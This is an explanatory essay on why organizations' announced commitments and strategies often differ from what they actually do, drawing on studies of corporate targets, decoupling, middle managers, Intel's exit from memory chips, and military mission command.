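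Outside scrutiny probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. Companies that received more media coverage of their emissions achieved more of their targets and let fewer disappear. *Information disclosure, CEO overconfidence, and share buyback completion rates* (Andriosopoulos, Andriosopoulos and Hoque, 2013) linked better disclosure to higher buyback completion rates in Britain, where companies have to disclose their share purchases precisely. But companies in countries that require environmental disclosure achieved fewer of their emissions targets, because more disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies were under more pressure and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it.

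Scrutiny can also be misdirected at companies that admit they failed. The media covered three of the failed companies, and all three had admitted failing. Headlines mentioned the failure at two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, and their shares did 4 to 6% worse than expected over the following days. Two cases prove little, but if they are typical, companies have a reason not to disclose their failures.

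### Announcements of what was already happening

Some announcements are easy to keep because they describe what the organization is already doing. The governing parties made 755 pledges to leave a policy as it was and kept 89% of them. Excluding these pledges lowers the share of all pledges kept from 59% to 56%, which suggests that they don't explain much of the parties' success. However, a pledge to change something may also describe a reform that officials have already begun.

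In Germany, governments also at least partly fulfilled 45% of the opposition's pledges, often because a governing party had made a similar pledge or because hardly anyone objected. A governing party's fulfillment rate therefore can't be credited entirely to its promises.

This problem is probably larger for the AI commitments. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so some of the evidence may predate the commitments. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would want customers to know anyway. Several also got credit for labelling AI-generated sound and images, though they made no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

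### What these studies miss

Organizations that expect to fail at something can choose not to announce it. The companies with 2020 emissions targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. Their success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies would succeed if all of them had to set targets. Political parties sometimes have the opposite incentive. They may promise more than they can deliver to please supporters or to have something to give up in coalition talks.

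Broad strategies are mostly absent from this research because they are hard to score. A researcher can count the shares a company bought, but could hardly score General Mills on its wish to become a great company. Thomson and colleagues had to leave out statements such as "we support fair treatment for all" for the same reason. The rates in the table are therefore for single commitments. An organization could keep most of these even as its overall strategy changed, or break several and still follow that strategy.

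Most of the studies also give every commitment the same weight. According to a study described in The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?*, the British Conservatives were less likely to keep the promises in their 2017 manifesto that voters thought more important. The party kept its promise to give parents maps of school buildings, but not its promise to cut net migration. A simple count of these two promises would give a follow-through rate of 50%.

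## Why do organizations adopt policies they do not practise?

An organization can sometimes get most of the benefit of a policy just by adopting it. Suppose the bakery chain's largest office customers will buy lunches only from caterers with a written policy on food waste. The chain writes one requiring every branch to weigh its unsold food each evening and to cut the amount by a fifth within a year. This satisfies the customers, but branch managers want to go home at closing time, so nobody weighs the food, and head office doesn't ask. Organization scholars call this decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy or structure while daily practice goes on separately from it.

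### Approval from outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the standard explanation of decoupling. They were sociologists at Stanford University who had studied schools, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws, professions and public opinion create shared beliefs about what a well-run organization has, such as a safety department. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths", because people take them for granted whether or not the department makes anyone safer.
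2. An organization that adopts the expected structures finds it easier to get money, staff and customers. One that leaves them out looks negligent, which can mean higher insurance premiums and legal costs.
3. The structures often don't suit the work. A general rule fits some cases badly, as when a school has to teach an official curriculum that is wrong for its pupils. Different outsiders may also demand structures that conflict with one another.
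4. The organization therefore keeps the structure but lets its staff work in whatever way is practical. This protects the work from unsuitable rules, and it protects the structure from evidence that it doesn't help.
5. Inspection would reveal the gap, so managers avoid it. They delegate work to professionals, keep goals vague and collect little information about results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore figures on how many they cure.

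Outsiders often go along with policies that are not practised. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this is easier than inspecting the work.

Instead of decoupling its policies from its practice, an organization could admit that the rules don't suit its work, but it would then lose the approval it adopted them for. It could promise to reform, but this would make its present arrangements look bad. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as simple fraud, because staff who keep up appearances often feel obliged to make things work behind the scenes, and they coordinate informally where the official rules would get in the way.

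Perrow had already described a gap between official and operative goals. Meyer and Rowan offered a reason why the gap lasts. They also predicted that this decoupling would be more common in schools, hospitals and government agencies than in car factories, because a buyer can inspect a car, but it's hard to judge a school by looking at one of its graduates.

Strategic plans can also win approval without guiding anyone's work. Meyer and Rowan observed that economists' projections help reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and that managers whose plans fail can point to the projections as proof that they were careful. A plan written for these purposes would have little predictive value. But their argument was theoretical, and for many years the evidence for it came mostly from case studies.

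### Incentive plans that nobody used

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested the idea on a large number of companies. From the 1970s on, many American boards adopted long-term incentive plans, which promise executives shares or cash if the company meets targets over several years. Shareholders liked these plans because they tied pay to results. A chief executive who preferred a safe salary could satisfy shareholders by having the board adopt a plan and then make no awards under it.

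Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 large American companies over two decades. Companies with powerful chief executives and companies that had been performing poorly were especially likely to adopt incentive plans for their chief executives without using them. Later adopters were less likely to use their plans than early ones, perhaps because respectable companies were by then expected to have one.

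Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, then looked at how investors responded. The 408 companies adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991 and never used 102 of them (52%). The table shows the average excess return on the companies' shares (the return beyond what similar shares would have earned) over the two days around the announcement. In about half the announcements, the company explained that the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders'.

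| | Plans used | Plans never used |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 95 | 102 |
| Excess return, all plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| With the explanation about shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Without it | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded companies about as much for plans they didn't use as for plans they did, and rewarded the explanation more than the use. A 2% rise in the value of a $5 billion company is $100 million.

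Investors may have acted reasonably. Companies that used their plans announced the first awards in the same document as the plan, so a careful reader could have noticed when there were none. But that reader could have expected awards to follow later, since nobody had yet shown otherwise. Westphal and Zajac also measured returns over more than a year, by which time readers could have seen from the next annual document that there were still no awards. Companies with unused plans still had an excess return of 1.96%. This is a weak test, however, because if a typical company's shares rise or fall by 25% a year for reasons specific to the company, chance could easily move the average for 102 companies by 2.5 percentage points.

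Unused plans also seemed to relieve pressure for other reforms. Many investors wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. In the three years after a company adopted a plan it never used, its odds of separating the two jobs were 56% lower, which would reduce a 5% chance in a given year to just over 2%. But a powerful chief executive might both leave the plan unused and keep the chair, which would produce the same pattern. Westphal and Zajac allowed for the board's power but could measure it only roughly.

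### Share repurchases that companies did not complete

Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) reports that investors' reaction to share repurchase announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good management changed. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large American companies that adopted 544 repurchase programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the five years before.

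Westphal and Zajac measured what share of the announced repurchases each company made each year. Companies bought back less when the chief executive was more powerful, meaning that he or she had served longer than most directors, had been in office when they joined, also chaired the board, or faced directors who owned few shares. Companies also bought back less if they had left an incentive plan unused, or if they shared a director with a company that had done so or had not completed its own repurchase programme. Most of these links to unfulfilled plans were stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac concluded that executives learn from their own or other people's experience that they can adopt a policy and not carry it out.

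The effects were small, though. On average, companies bought back about 9% of the announced shares in a year. After allowing for other differences between companies, Westphal and Zajac found that a chief executive whose power was one standard deviation above average lowered this by only about 0.4 percentage points. Knowing who controls the board would therefore improve a forecast of repurchases only slightly.

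An incomplete repurchase is also weaker evidence of decoupling than an unused incentive plan. Companies can have good financial reasons for buying fewer shares than they announced, whereas a board can make an award under an incentive plan in almost any year. Stephens and Weisbach found a much higher completion rate, which suggests that most programmes were real. In *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry accepts that some companies announce programmes they never mean to pursue, but says this is rare.

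### When a decision takes the place of action

In Meyer and Rowan's account, adopting a policy for show leaves practice unchanged. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization scholar, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) and later work that deciding on an action can make an organization less likely to take it.

Suppose a city council faces residents who want less traffic and shopkeepers who want more parking. It can't fully satisfy both, but it can make speeches about clean air, vote to reduce traffic by 2035, and build a car park. Brunsson called this organized hypocrisy, in which talk, decisions and actions satisfy different audiences. The vote eases pressure from residents, which makes the car park easier to build, and building it gives the council more reason to talk about clean air. Brunsson didn't mean "hypocrisy" purely as a criticism, because a council that always acted as it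 talked might lose one group's support altogether.

If Brunsson is right, a decision can be evidence that the opposite action will follow, so an observer who hears the council vote for less traffic should think a car park more likely. This is hard to test because cities with the worst traffic may both adopt more traffic plans and build more car parks, even if the plans don't make the car parks any easier to build. A fair comparison would need councils under similar pressure, only some of which had adopted a plan. Westphal and Zajac's finding about chief executives who chair the board comes fairly close, although there the policy seemed to hold back a different reform from the one it promised.

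The gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, can be either deliberate or emergent in Mintzberg's terms. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways. Where outsiders knew much less than managers about the company's actions, managers decoupled on purpose. Where outsiders made conflicting demands and managers disagreed about how to respond, different parts of the company acted independently and the gap emerged without anyone planning it.

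### When a policy for show becomes real

Public talk can also push an organization into acting. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that companies' statements about social responsibility are often "aspirational talk", which describes what a company would like to be. Such statements raise expectations that employees and critics can later hold the company to. If critics punished every gap between talk and practice, companies might simply promise less. The argument is plausible and fits Kiesler's evidence that people resist changing a course they have talked about, but it doesn't show how often companies live up to their aspirations.

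In a 2010 case study, András Tilcsik described how a government agency in a post-communist country adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show. To run the system, the agency hired people who were trained in such methods and believed in them. As they gained influence, the agency began to budget the way it had claimed to.

Tim Hallett's study of an American elementary school, also published in 2010, shows why an organization might prefer to leave a policy unenforced, even when hardly anyone objects to it on paper. The school had officially accepted that its teachers were accountable for following set standards, but in practice they had run their classrooms as they liked. When a new principal began to monitor their teaching closely, many teachers found the enforcement so distressing that they organized against the principal.

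Whether an organization practises a policy seems to depend mainly on who checks the practice and what the most powerful people in the organization want. In Hallett's school, teachers were already accountable on paper when the principal started to check their work. At Tilcsik's agency, supporters of the budgeting system gained the power to use it. Chief executives with power over the board, by contrast, more often left incentive plans unused. Pressure from outsiders who look only at the formal policy has much less effect. Large institutional investors had pushed for measures such as repurchases, but companies in which they owned more shares tended to carry out slightly less of their repurchase programmes.

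An outsider judging whether a policy will affect practice should therefore look for a budget, regular records of the practice, and an official with the authority to enforce the policy. Whether the organization followed its earlier policies is also useful evidence. Nobody enforces the bakery chain's waste policy, so it should barely change a forecast of how much bread the branches throw away.

### Policies that people practise without serving their purpose

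Suppose the office customers start asking for the waste records every month. Branch managers now weigh their unsold food each evening and send in the figures, but they bake and throw away as much as before. The chain practises the weighing rule, but the rule does not reduce waste.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between means and ends from the more familiar gap between policy and practice. They argue that the means-ends gap has become the more common and important of the two, because organizations face growing pressure to be transparent and to do what their policies require. They base this judgment about the trend on a review of existing research, not a count of cases.

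They expect such organizations to become more complex, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their main goals, because it is hard to tell whether the required activities achieve anything. The bakery chain might appoint a waste coordinator, redesign the weighing form every year, and use staff time that could have gone into predicting lunch sales.

The chain's follow-through rate would be 100% if a researcher scored it on weighing its waste, but zero if the researcher scored it on cutting waste by a fifth. The policy would now be a good guide to what branch managers do at closing time, but still not to how much food they throw away.

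## What happens to a strategy on its way down the hierarchy?

Even leaders who intend to carry out a strategy depend on other people to do it. Suppose the bakery chain's directors tell all 40 branches to open an hour earlier, and six months later 12 of them still open at the old time. The instruction may never have reached those 12 managers clearly, or they may have thought it applied only to large branches. They may have understood it and not wanted to get up earlier. Or they may have known that nobody on their street buys bread before eight. The follow-through rate is 70% in each case, but the directors would do better to leave the 12 branches alone only in the last case.

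### When the message gets lost

In 2015, Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull published results from a survey of strategy execution in more than 400 companies. London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities* reports that the survey asked 11,000 senior executives and managers to list their company's top three to five priorities. Only a third could name the top three. Even with five tries, only about half could name the same priority.

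A message could fade this much through small losses at each layer of management. Suppose a strategy has 100 details and goes through five layers, each of which passes on 90% of what it receives. About 59 details (100 × 0.9⁵) would reach the bottom. This assumes that each layer drops details at random, that nobody adds any, and that nobody can recover a lost detail from another source. If every layer instead left out the same ten awkward details, 90 would reach the bottom, though the missing ten might be the ones that mattered most.

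More details reach the bottom if people check what was heard. If each manager repeats the message to the person who gave it, and this recovers half of what was missed, each layer passes on 95% and 77 details reach the bottom. If it recovers four-fifths, 90 do so. The directors could also ask the bottom layer what it had heard and send the 41 missing details down again. With the same losses, 24 of those would arrive, for a total of 83. The same arithmetic applies to any chain of handovers, including those between army officers or between AI agents that share a task.

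The survey result is close to what this model predicts. A manager three layers down would have a 73% chance of hearing about each priority, and so a 39% chance of hearing about all three. But the model also predicts that everyone who wrote the strategy could name its priorities, and only slightly more than half of the managers involved in developing it could. Much of the confusion must therefore have existed before the message started down the hierarchy. Some companies probably had too many priorities or had never agreed on them, and repeating the message more often would not have helped.

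The survey may also exaggerate the problem. Some of the respondents were attending a London Business School course on executing strategy, and companies that send managers on such a course may be those that find it difficult. Managers can also act on a priority without being able to recite it. A branch manager who is told to open early can do so every day without being able to say which of the company's priorities this serves.

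### When managers work out what it means

Even when a message passes down the hierarchy unchanged, people can interpret it differently. Julia Balogun and Gerry Johnson studied a British utility whose senior managers were replacing a hierarchy with a more decentralized organization. They had middle managers keep diaries during the change, which made the evidence less vulnerable to hindsight than later interviews would have been.

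In *Organizational Restructuring and Middle Manager Sensemaking*, Balogun and Johnson (2004) found that middle managers began with a shared understanding of how their company worked. As the restructuring split them up, groups of managers formed separate views of what was happening. Eventually they again shared a general understanding of the new organization, though the details differed between its parts. They worked much of this out by talking with one another, often with no senior manager present.

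In a 2005 article on the same company, *From Intended Strategies to Unintended Outcomes*, Balogun and Johnson argued that these conversations produced both results that senior managers wanted and results they did not. A plan for a new structure defines what each unit does, but managers have to settle how the units should treat one another. If two units are supposed to act as customer and supplier, for example, their managers have to decide whether to keep helping each other out or insist on the contract. They base this decision partly on gossip and on how other managers behave.

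A study of one company can't show how common this is, and a restructuring that changes everyone's job probably gives managers more to interpret than an instruction about opening hours. Diaries also have gaps. *Strategic change and sensemaking practice* analysed 355 of a possible 504 weekly online diary entries from 42 middle managers in three organizations over 12 weeks. If managers skipped the diary in their busiest weeks, the missing entries might be the most interesting.

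Given this finding, senior managers who want to know how people understand a strategy could ask managers in several units what they now plan to do differently, and compare the answers. Senior managers will learn little about this from rereading their own announcement.

### When managers resist

Middle managers sometimes fully understand a strategy and still work against it. Guth and Macmillan (1986), in *Strategy implementation versus middle management self‐interest*, started from expectancy theory, a psychological theory of motivation which holds that people make an effort if they believe they can do what is asked, that doing it will have the promised result, and that they will value the result. Guth and Macmillan added "counter effort", the effort managers make to stop a strategy they expect to harm them.

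Suppose a branch manager would earn a $2,000 bonus if early opening succeeds, and thinks it has a 25% chance of succeeding. The expected bonus is $500. If the earlier start also costs the manager $1,500 in childcare, the manager expects to lose $1,000, and so has a reason to argue against early opening at meetings, or to open late and report that no customers came.

Guth and Macmillan found what they called strong, if indirect, evidence that managers who thought a strategy threatened their interests would intervene against it. Such managers could redirect it, delay it, carry it out badly or even sabotage it completely. But the study did not show how much of the gap between plans and actions comes from self-interest. Managers also have many other reasons to depart from a plan. *How Middle Managers Can Distort Strategy*, which reports interviews with 40 middle managers about 122 strategies,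 lists disagreement with the strategy, weak monitoring, poor incentives and a lack of resources.

A lack of time can also look like resistance. Homkes told London Business School that managers feel unable to refuse requests from other departments, so they agree to everything and some of it never gets done. According to the survey report, fewer than 10% of senior managers trust colleagues in other units to deliver all of the time. Managers who don't trust their colleagues do the work themselves, which leaves less time for what they have promised. A director who treats this as disloyalty and adds another progress report will take up more of that time.

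### Proposals that rise from below

So far the strategy has come from the top and the people below have changed it. Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School, who studied how a large company chose its investments around 1970, described a process that runs mostly in the other direction. Robert Burgelman of Stanford later extended his account. In outline, it works as follows:

1. People who work closely with a product or its customers see an opportunity or a problem, and turn it into a proposal.
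2. A middle manager decides whether to support the proposal. Managers can't push every idea, and backing one that fails can damage their careers, so most proposals go no further.
3. Top managers choose among the proposals that still have support. They rarely see the others, but they influence which ones survive by deciding how the company measures results, promotes people and allocates money.

Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a blog about law firms, quotes Bower and his colleague Clark Gilbert as saying that a firm's strategy is the combined result of what managers do, which ideas they bring forward and which of those ideas get funded.

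In *Strategy Is Destiny*, Burgelman distinguishes "induced" initiatives, which fit the official strategy, from "autonomous" ones, which fall outside it. An autonomous initiative needs a supporter who can persuade top managers to change the official strategy to include it. Burgelman thinks top managers should make that change only once they are reasonably certain that the initiative is viable. If a company follows this advice, part of any new official strategy will describe something the company has already begun.

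Burgelman did not think companies should welcome every idea from below. Most autonomous initiatives fail to keep their funding. Too many can spread money and skilled people thinly, and the worst can weaken a company's existing position without giving it an equally secure new one.

Rules and incentives can also block senior managers' plans even when no one opposes them. *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation* (Christensen and Donovan, 2008) describes the European arm of a large consulting firm that decided in 1996 to drop its small clients, concentrate on the world's 1,000 largest companies, and become Europe's leading adviser on electronic commerce. By 1999 it had carried out the change of clients flawlessly and its profits had risen sharply, but none of its projects that year concerned electronic commerce. The largest companies were among the slowest to take an interest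 in it, so the firm had dropped the customers it needed for that part of the strategy.

Career paths can have a similar effect. Christensen and Donovan note that many companies move promising managers to a new job every two years or so. These managers tend to favour projects that will pay off before they leave, so even if the company has a ten-year strategy, most of the projects they propose are likely to be two-year ones.

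### How Intel left the memory business

Intel's exit from its original business is the best-known example of a strategy changing from below. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded the company in 1968, and it became the leading maker of DRAMs, the chips computers use as working memory. In 1971, during a project for a Japanese calculator company, an Intel engineer invented the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. Through the 1970s Intel sold microprocessors for many small uses, but DRAMs still brought in most of its revenue.

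Intel makes its chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and its factories could process only a limited number of them. Christensen and Donovan describe how the company divided this capacity. Each month the sales department gave the production schedulers a forecast for every product, and the accountants ranked the products by profit margin per wafer. The product with the highest margin got all the capacity it needed to meet its forecast, then the product with the second-highest did, and so on down to the last product, which got whatever was left.

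The table shows how this rule could take away a business's production capacity. The figures are invented, for a factory that can process 1,000 wafers a month. EPROMs are memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Between the two months, the price of DRAMs collapses and demand for the other chips grows.

| Chip | Margin per wafer, first month | Wafers needed | Wafers received | Margin per wafer, later month | Wafers needed | Wafers received |
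|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | $3,000 | 200 | 200 | $3,000 | 400 | 400 |
| DRAMs | $2,500 | 500 | 500 | $500 | 500 | 100 |
| EPROMs | $2,000 | 400 | 300 | $2,000 | 500 | 500 |

DRAMs fall from half of production to a tenth, although customers want as many as before and nobody has decided to make fewer.

Something like this happened at Intel in the early 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers drove down the price of DRAMs. Intel's senior managers still regarded DRAMs as the "technology driver", the product on which its engineers learned skills they needed for the other products. According to Christensen and Donovan, they kept spending two-thirds of the research and development budget on DRAMs while the factories were switching to other chips. Stanford GSB (1996) reports that many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company after its share of that market had fallen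 to 2 or 3%.

Andy Grove, Intel's president, eventually asked Moore what they would do if they had just bought the company. Moore answered that they would get out of memory. By then memory made up only 4% of Intel's sales, according to the consultancy Innosight's summary of an article by Bower and Gilbert. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) puts the DRAM share at 5% in 1984. In November of that year Moore and Grove decided not to manufacture a DRAM their engineers had just developed, and a year later they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs.

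### Who decided?

In Burgelman's interpretation, middle managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984, and Moore and Grove later endorsed the decision. In Lécuyer's history, the top managers are less passive. In 1983 demand exceeded what the factories could make, and the heads of manufacturing decided to reserve capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips. Moore and Grove supported them. From the start, Moore and Noyce had wanted Intel to be first with complex chips, charge high prices and drop each product once competitors copied it.

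By following the production rule, the schedulers therefore carried out one of the founders' intentions while undermining another. Favouring profitable chips was deliberate, but abandoning DRAMs was an emergent result that the people who approved the rule had not asked for. The schedulers were not resisting the official strategy or replacing it with a better one of their own. The rule brought useful information about the market into their decisions, because margins fell as soon as Japanese competition made DRAMs a bad business.

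The familiar account of Intel's move from memory to microprocessors also oversimplifies the change. Lécuyer describes EPROMs, which are memory chips too, as the company's most profitable products at the time. Microprocessors made up only about a third of its sales in the mid-1980s.

Leaving the DRAM market was not enough to rescue Intel. The price of EPROMs fell by 90% in nine months, and the company lost $200 million in 1986. Lécuyer argues that Intel could not have recovered without thoroughly reforming its factories, which Moore and Grove ordered from the top. They also refused to let other manufacturers make Intel's new 386 microprocessor, which gave the company control over the chip's price. The production rule made Intel's exit from DRAMs earlier and less painful, but the company would probably have had to leave under a different rule too, since most American chip makers left that market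 in 1985.

Intel's rule could also have done harm, because favouring today's most profitable product deprives a new one of resources when it needs several years to become profitable. Intel was fortunate that its microprocessors already had high margins when the DRAM business collapsed.

Intel's official strategy and research budget would both have been poor guides to what it would make in 1984, and its monthly ranking of margins would have been a much better one. More generally, an organization's rule for dividing its scarcest resource is probably a better guide to what it will do than its stated priorities, at least over the next year or two.

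### Warnings that don't reach the top

Information can also get lost on its way up. The American manager of Intel's sales office in Tokyo repeatedly warned head office that Japanese factories had higher yields, meaning that a larger share of their chips was usable. Eugene Flath, who ran chip production, later recalled, "Nobody believed him, including me." Intel's engineers began visiting Japanese factories in late 1983 to look for companies that could make its older chips, and found yields of around 90%. Intel's own yields had reached only about 50% by the middle of 1984.

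Burgelman and Grove later wrote that such warnings usually come from middle managers or salespeople, who spend more time outside the company than its leaders do. They advised top managers to encourage debate but end it with a clear decision. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't help with the hardest part, telling a good warning from the many that turn out to be wrong.

### Does middle managers' influence improve performance?

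In *The strategy process, middle management involvement, and organizational performance*, Bill Wooldridge and Steven Floyd (1990) studied 20 organizations and found that those whose middle managers helped to form the strategy tended to perform better. Middle managers' understanding of the strategy and commitment to it were not related to performance.

If that is right, the managers in Sull and Homkes's survey who couldn't name their company's priorities may have done less damage than one would think. But 20 organizations are too few to rule out a link between understanding and performance. If the true correlation were 0.3, which is larger than the average found for formal planning, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four. Successful companies may have more time to consult their managers, so the link between involvement and performance doesn't show that involvement improves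 results.

Floyd and Wooldridge (1997), in *Middle Management’s Strategic Influence and Organizational Performance*, distinguished two kinds of influence among 259 middle managers. Downward influence includes putting the strategy into practice, and upward influence includes bringing new ideas and information to senior managers. Firms did better when their middle managers had similar levels of downward influence but different levels of upward influence. Managers whose units dealt with the outside world, as Intel's Tokyo office did, reported more influence overall.

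One plausible reason is that a strategy works badly if only some units carry it out, whereas a company needs only a few people to notice that the market has changed. The study can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the Intel case fairly well, since every factory had to follow the same production rule, while one sales office had the crucial information about Japan.

### When is a departure from the plan a good sign?

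The bakery's directors can learn a good deal from which 12 branches still open late.

| Why branches open late | Where they would tend to be | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The message got lost | Scattered across the chain | Ask the managers what the instruction was |
| Managers reinterpreted it | Among managers who talk to one another | Ask which branches they think it covers |
| Managers resisted it | Where an early start costs the manager most | Pay for the extra hour and see who complies |
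| Managers knew better | Where there is little early trade | Open some branches early for a month and count the sales |

The last two are the hardest to separate, because a manager who hates early mornings may also be right that the street is empty. The monthly trial is useful because its result doesn't depend on the manager's motives. A manager who told head office in the first week that early opening would lose money, and sent the till records, is also more credible than one whose late opening was discovered in an inspection. But openness is a useful clue only if managers can disagree safely, because in a company that punishes disagreement, the well-informed ones will hide their departures from the plan too.

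A departure from the plan more often signals failure when it varies with managers' convenience or with who happened to hear the instruction. It more often reflects local knowledge when it varies with local conditions, but even then a decision that suits one branch can hurt the chain. Suppose a branch saves $50 a day in wages by opening late, but the chain has advertised that every branch opens at seven, and customers who find one door locked stop relying on the others. If that costs the other branches $80 a day, the chain loses $30 a day even though the manager's local knowledge is accurate.

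## How do armies keep action in line with intent when plans fail?

Armies try to settle in advance how far a subordinate may depart from orders. The bakery's directors judged afterwards whether a manager had a good reason for ignoring an instruction, but nobody has time for a monthly review in battle. Many armies now teach *mission command*, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

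### Friction

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" for the many small troubles that make simple things difficult in war. He illustrated it with a traveller who expects two easy stages at the end of a day's journey, but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then hills, bad roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive anywhere.

An army has more of these troubles because every soldier can cause one. One man can delay a battalion that the plan treats as a single unit, and danger and exhaustion make delays more likely. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. The troubles also add up. If an attack needs twelve companies in place by dawn, and each has an independent 95% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all twelve will be there is only 54%.

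Clausewitz thought a commander with an iron will could push through friction but would wear out the army. He wanted generals to know friction from experience, so they would overcome it where possible and not expect more precision than it allows.

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat there changes the situation too much for anyone to see past it. He still planned the mobilization and first concentration of his troops. The saying "No plan survives contact with the enemy," which the quotation collection WIST traces to an essay he wrote in 1871, overstates his claim.

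In his history of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, Moltke rejected the common belief that he had planned the whole campaign in advance and then largely followed the plan. He had intended to take Paris from the start, but chose many of the steps along the way as events allowed. His account is fairly credible because he was admitting that his success was partly unplanned.

### How mission command works

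Prussian reformers began to develop this way of commanding after Napoleon crushed their army at Jena in 1806. The Germans called it *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, Moltke was appalled by how much paper officers used for orders in the 1858 war games. He told them an order should contain only what the subordinate could not decide alone.

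The modern American version, which the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) sets out, works roughly as follows:

1. The superior states the *commander's intent*, which is the purpose of the operation and its end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when it is over. The superior also assigns tasks, troops and supplies, and sets any limits.
2. The subordinate repeats the task back, so that the superior can correct misunderstandings at once. The subordinate then chooses the means, writes a plan and explains it to the superior.
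3. The superior approves the plan or asks for changes, and may provide more resources or alter the wider plan to suit it.
4. If events upset the plan, the subordinate acts on the intent without waiting for new orders, and reports. The superior then adjusts what other units are doing.

Suppose a battalion commander orders a company to hold a bridge so that retreating troops can cross the river, and enemy shells destroy the bridge. The company can no longer carry out its task, but if its commander knows the purpose, the company can look for a place where the troops can ford the river.

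The U.S. Army wants a commander's intent to be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, but the 97 American intent statements that the psychologist Gary Klein collected ran from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander's long written statement told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked what his own task was, the brigade commander expressed the intent much better by telling him that if he got it wrong, another unit could not get through.

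### Two campaigns

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant wrote to his subordinate William Sherman about the coming campaign against the Confederacy. Grant told him to break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its resources for war. Grant said he would not lay down a plan, but asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant's other forces.

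Sherman captured Atlanta in September. The Confederate army, by then under John Hood, escaped and later marched towards Tennessee. Sherman left part of his force to deal with it and proposed to march the rest to the sea, wrecking railways and supplies on the way. Grant at first thought Sherman should finish off Hood, but then agreed. Sherman had departed from one part of his original task to pursue another, and he and Grant had adjusted the plan together. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, Grant had an umbrella strategy. A reader of Grant's letter could have predicted an invasion of Georgia, but probably not a march to Savannah.

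With detailed orders, the superior specifies routes, times and methods, and subordinates need permission to depart from them. *The Myth of Mission Command*, an opinion article in The Strategy Bridge, gives the American-led attack on Iraqi forces in February 1991 as an example. VII Corps swung through the desert towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The corps kept rigidly to its control measures, the lines and boundaries on a map that limit where and when each unit may move. According to the article, this pushed the Republican Guard "out the back door", and the Guard could fight again a few weeks later.

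The control measures were only partly to blame, because President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours. Commanders also had good reason to keep fast-moving tank units apart. Even with these precautions, friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the war.

### Why more detail can make matters worse

Stephen Bungay, a military historian who also worked at a British business school, used the ideas of Clausewitz and Moltke to explain why companies struggle to carry out their plans. In *The Art of Action* (2011), he divided the problem into three gaps. *Closing Implementation Gaps*, a review of the book in strategy+business, reports that leaders usually respond to each gap by demanding more detail, which makes it harder for people to act effectively.

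| Gap | What differs | Usual response | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What leaders would like to know and what they know | More information | The situation changes while they wait for it |
| Alignment | What leaders want people to do and what people do | More detailed instructions | People follow instructions that no longer fit |
| Effects | What leaders expect actions to achieve and what the actions achieve | More detailed controls | People need permission before they can react |

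These responses arise because people find uncertainty uncomfortable and try to eliminate it, according to a passage from Bungay in Cranfield University's *Book Review*.

Samuels (2014) explains in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)* that the gaps also affect one another. If headquarters knows less than the troops, detailed orders can close the alignment gap but widen the effects gap, because everyone does as told but their actions don't have the intended effect. According to The Strategy Bridge, during the advance on Baghdad in 2003 the commander of the leading American division knew what was happening 24 hours before his headquarters did. A detailed order for his next move would have been based on the previous day's battle. Strict orders also deprive subordinates of practice in using their judgment, and their inexperience then seems to justify more strict orders.

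However, headquarters sometimes knows more than the commanders below it. In August 1870 Moltke himself bypassed two army commanders and sent detailed orders to several corps. He knew the roads and the position of each corps better than they did, and if every general had chosen his own route, the columns would have blocked one another. Samuels also accepts that new recruits may need detailed orders because they can't yet be trusted to improvise. The U.S. Army recommends tighter control when several units have to act closely together in a short time, such as when they cross a river.

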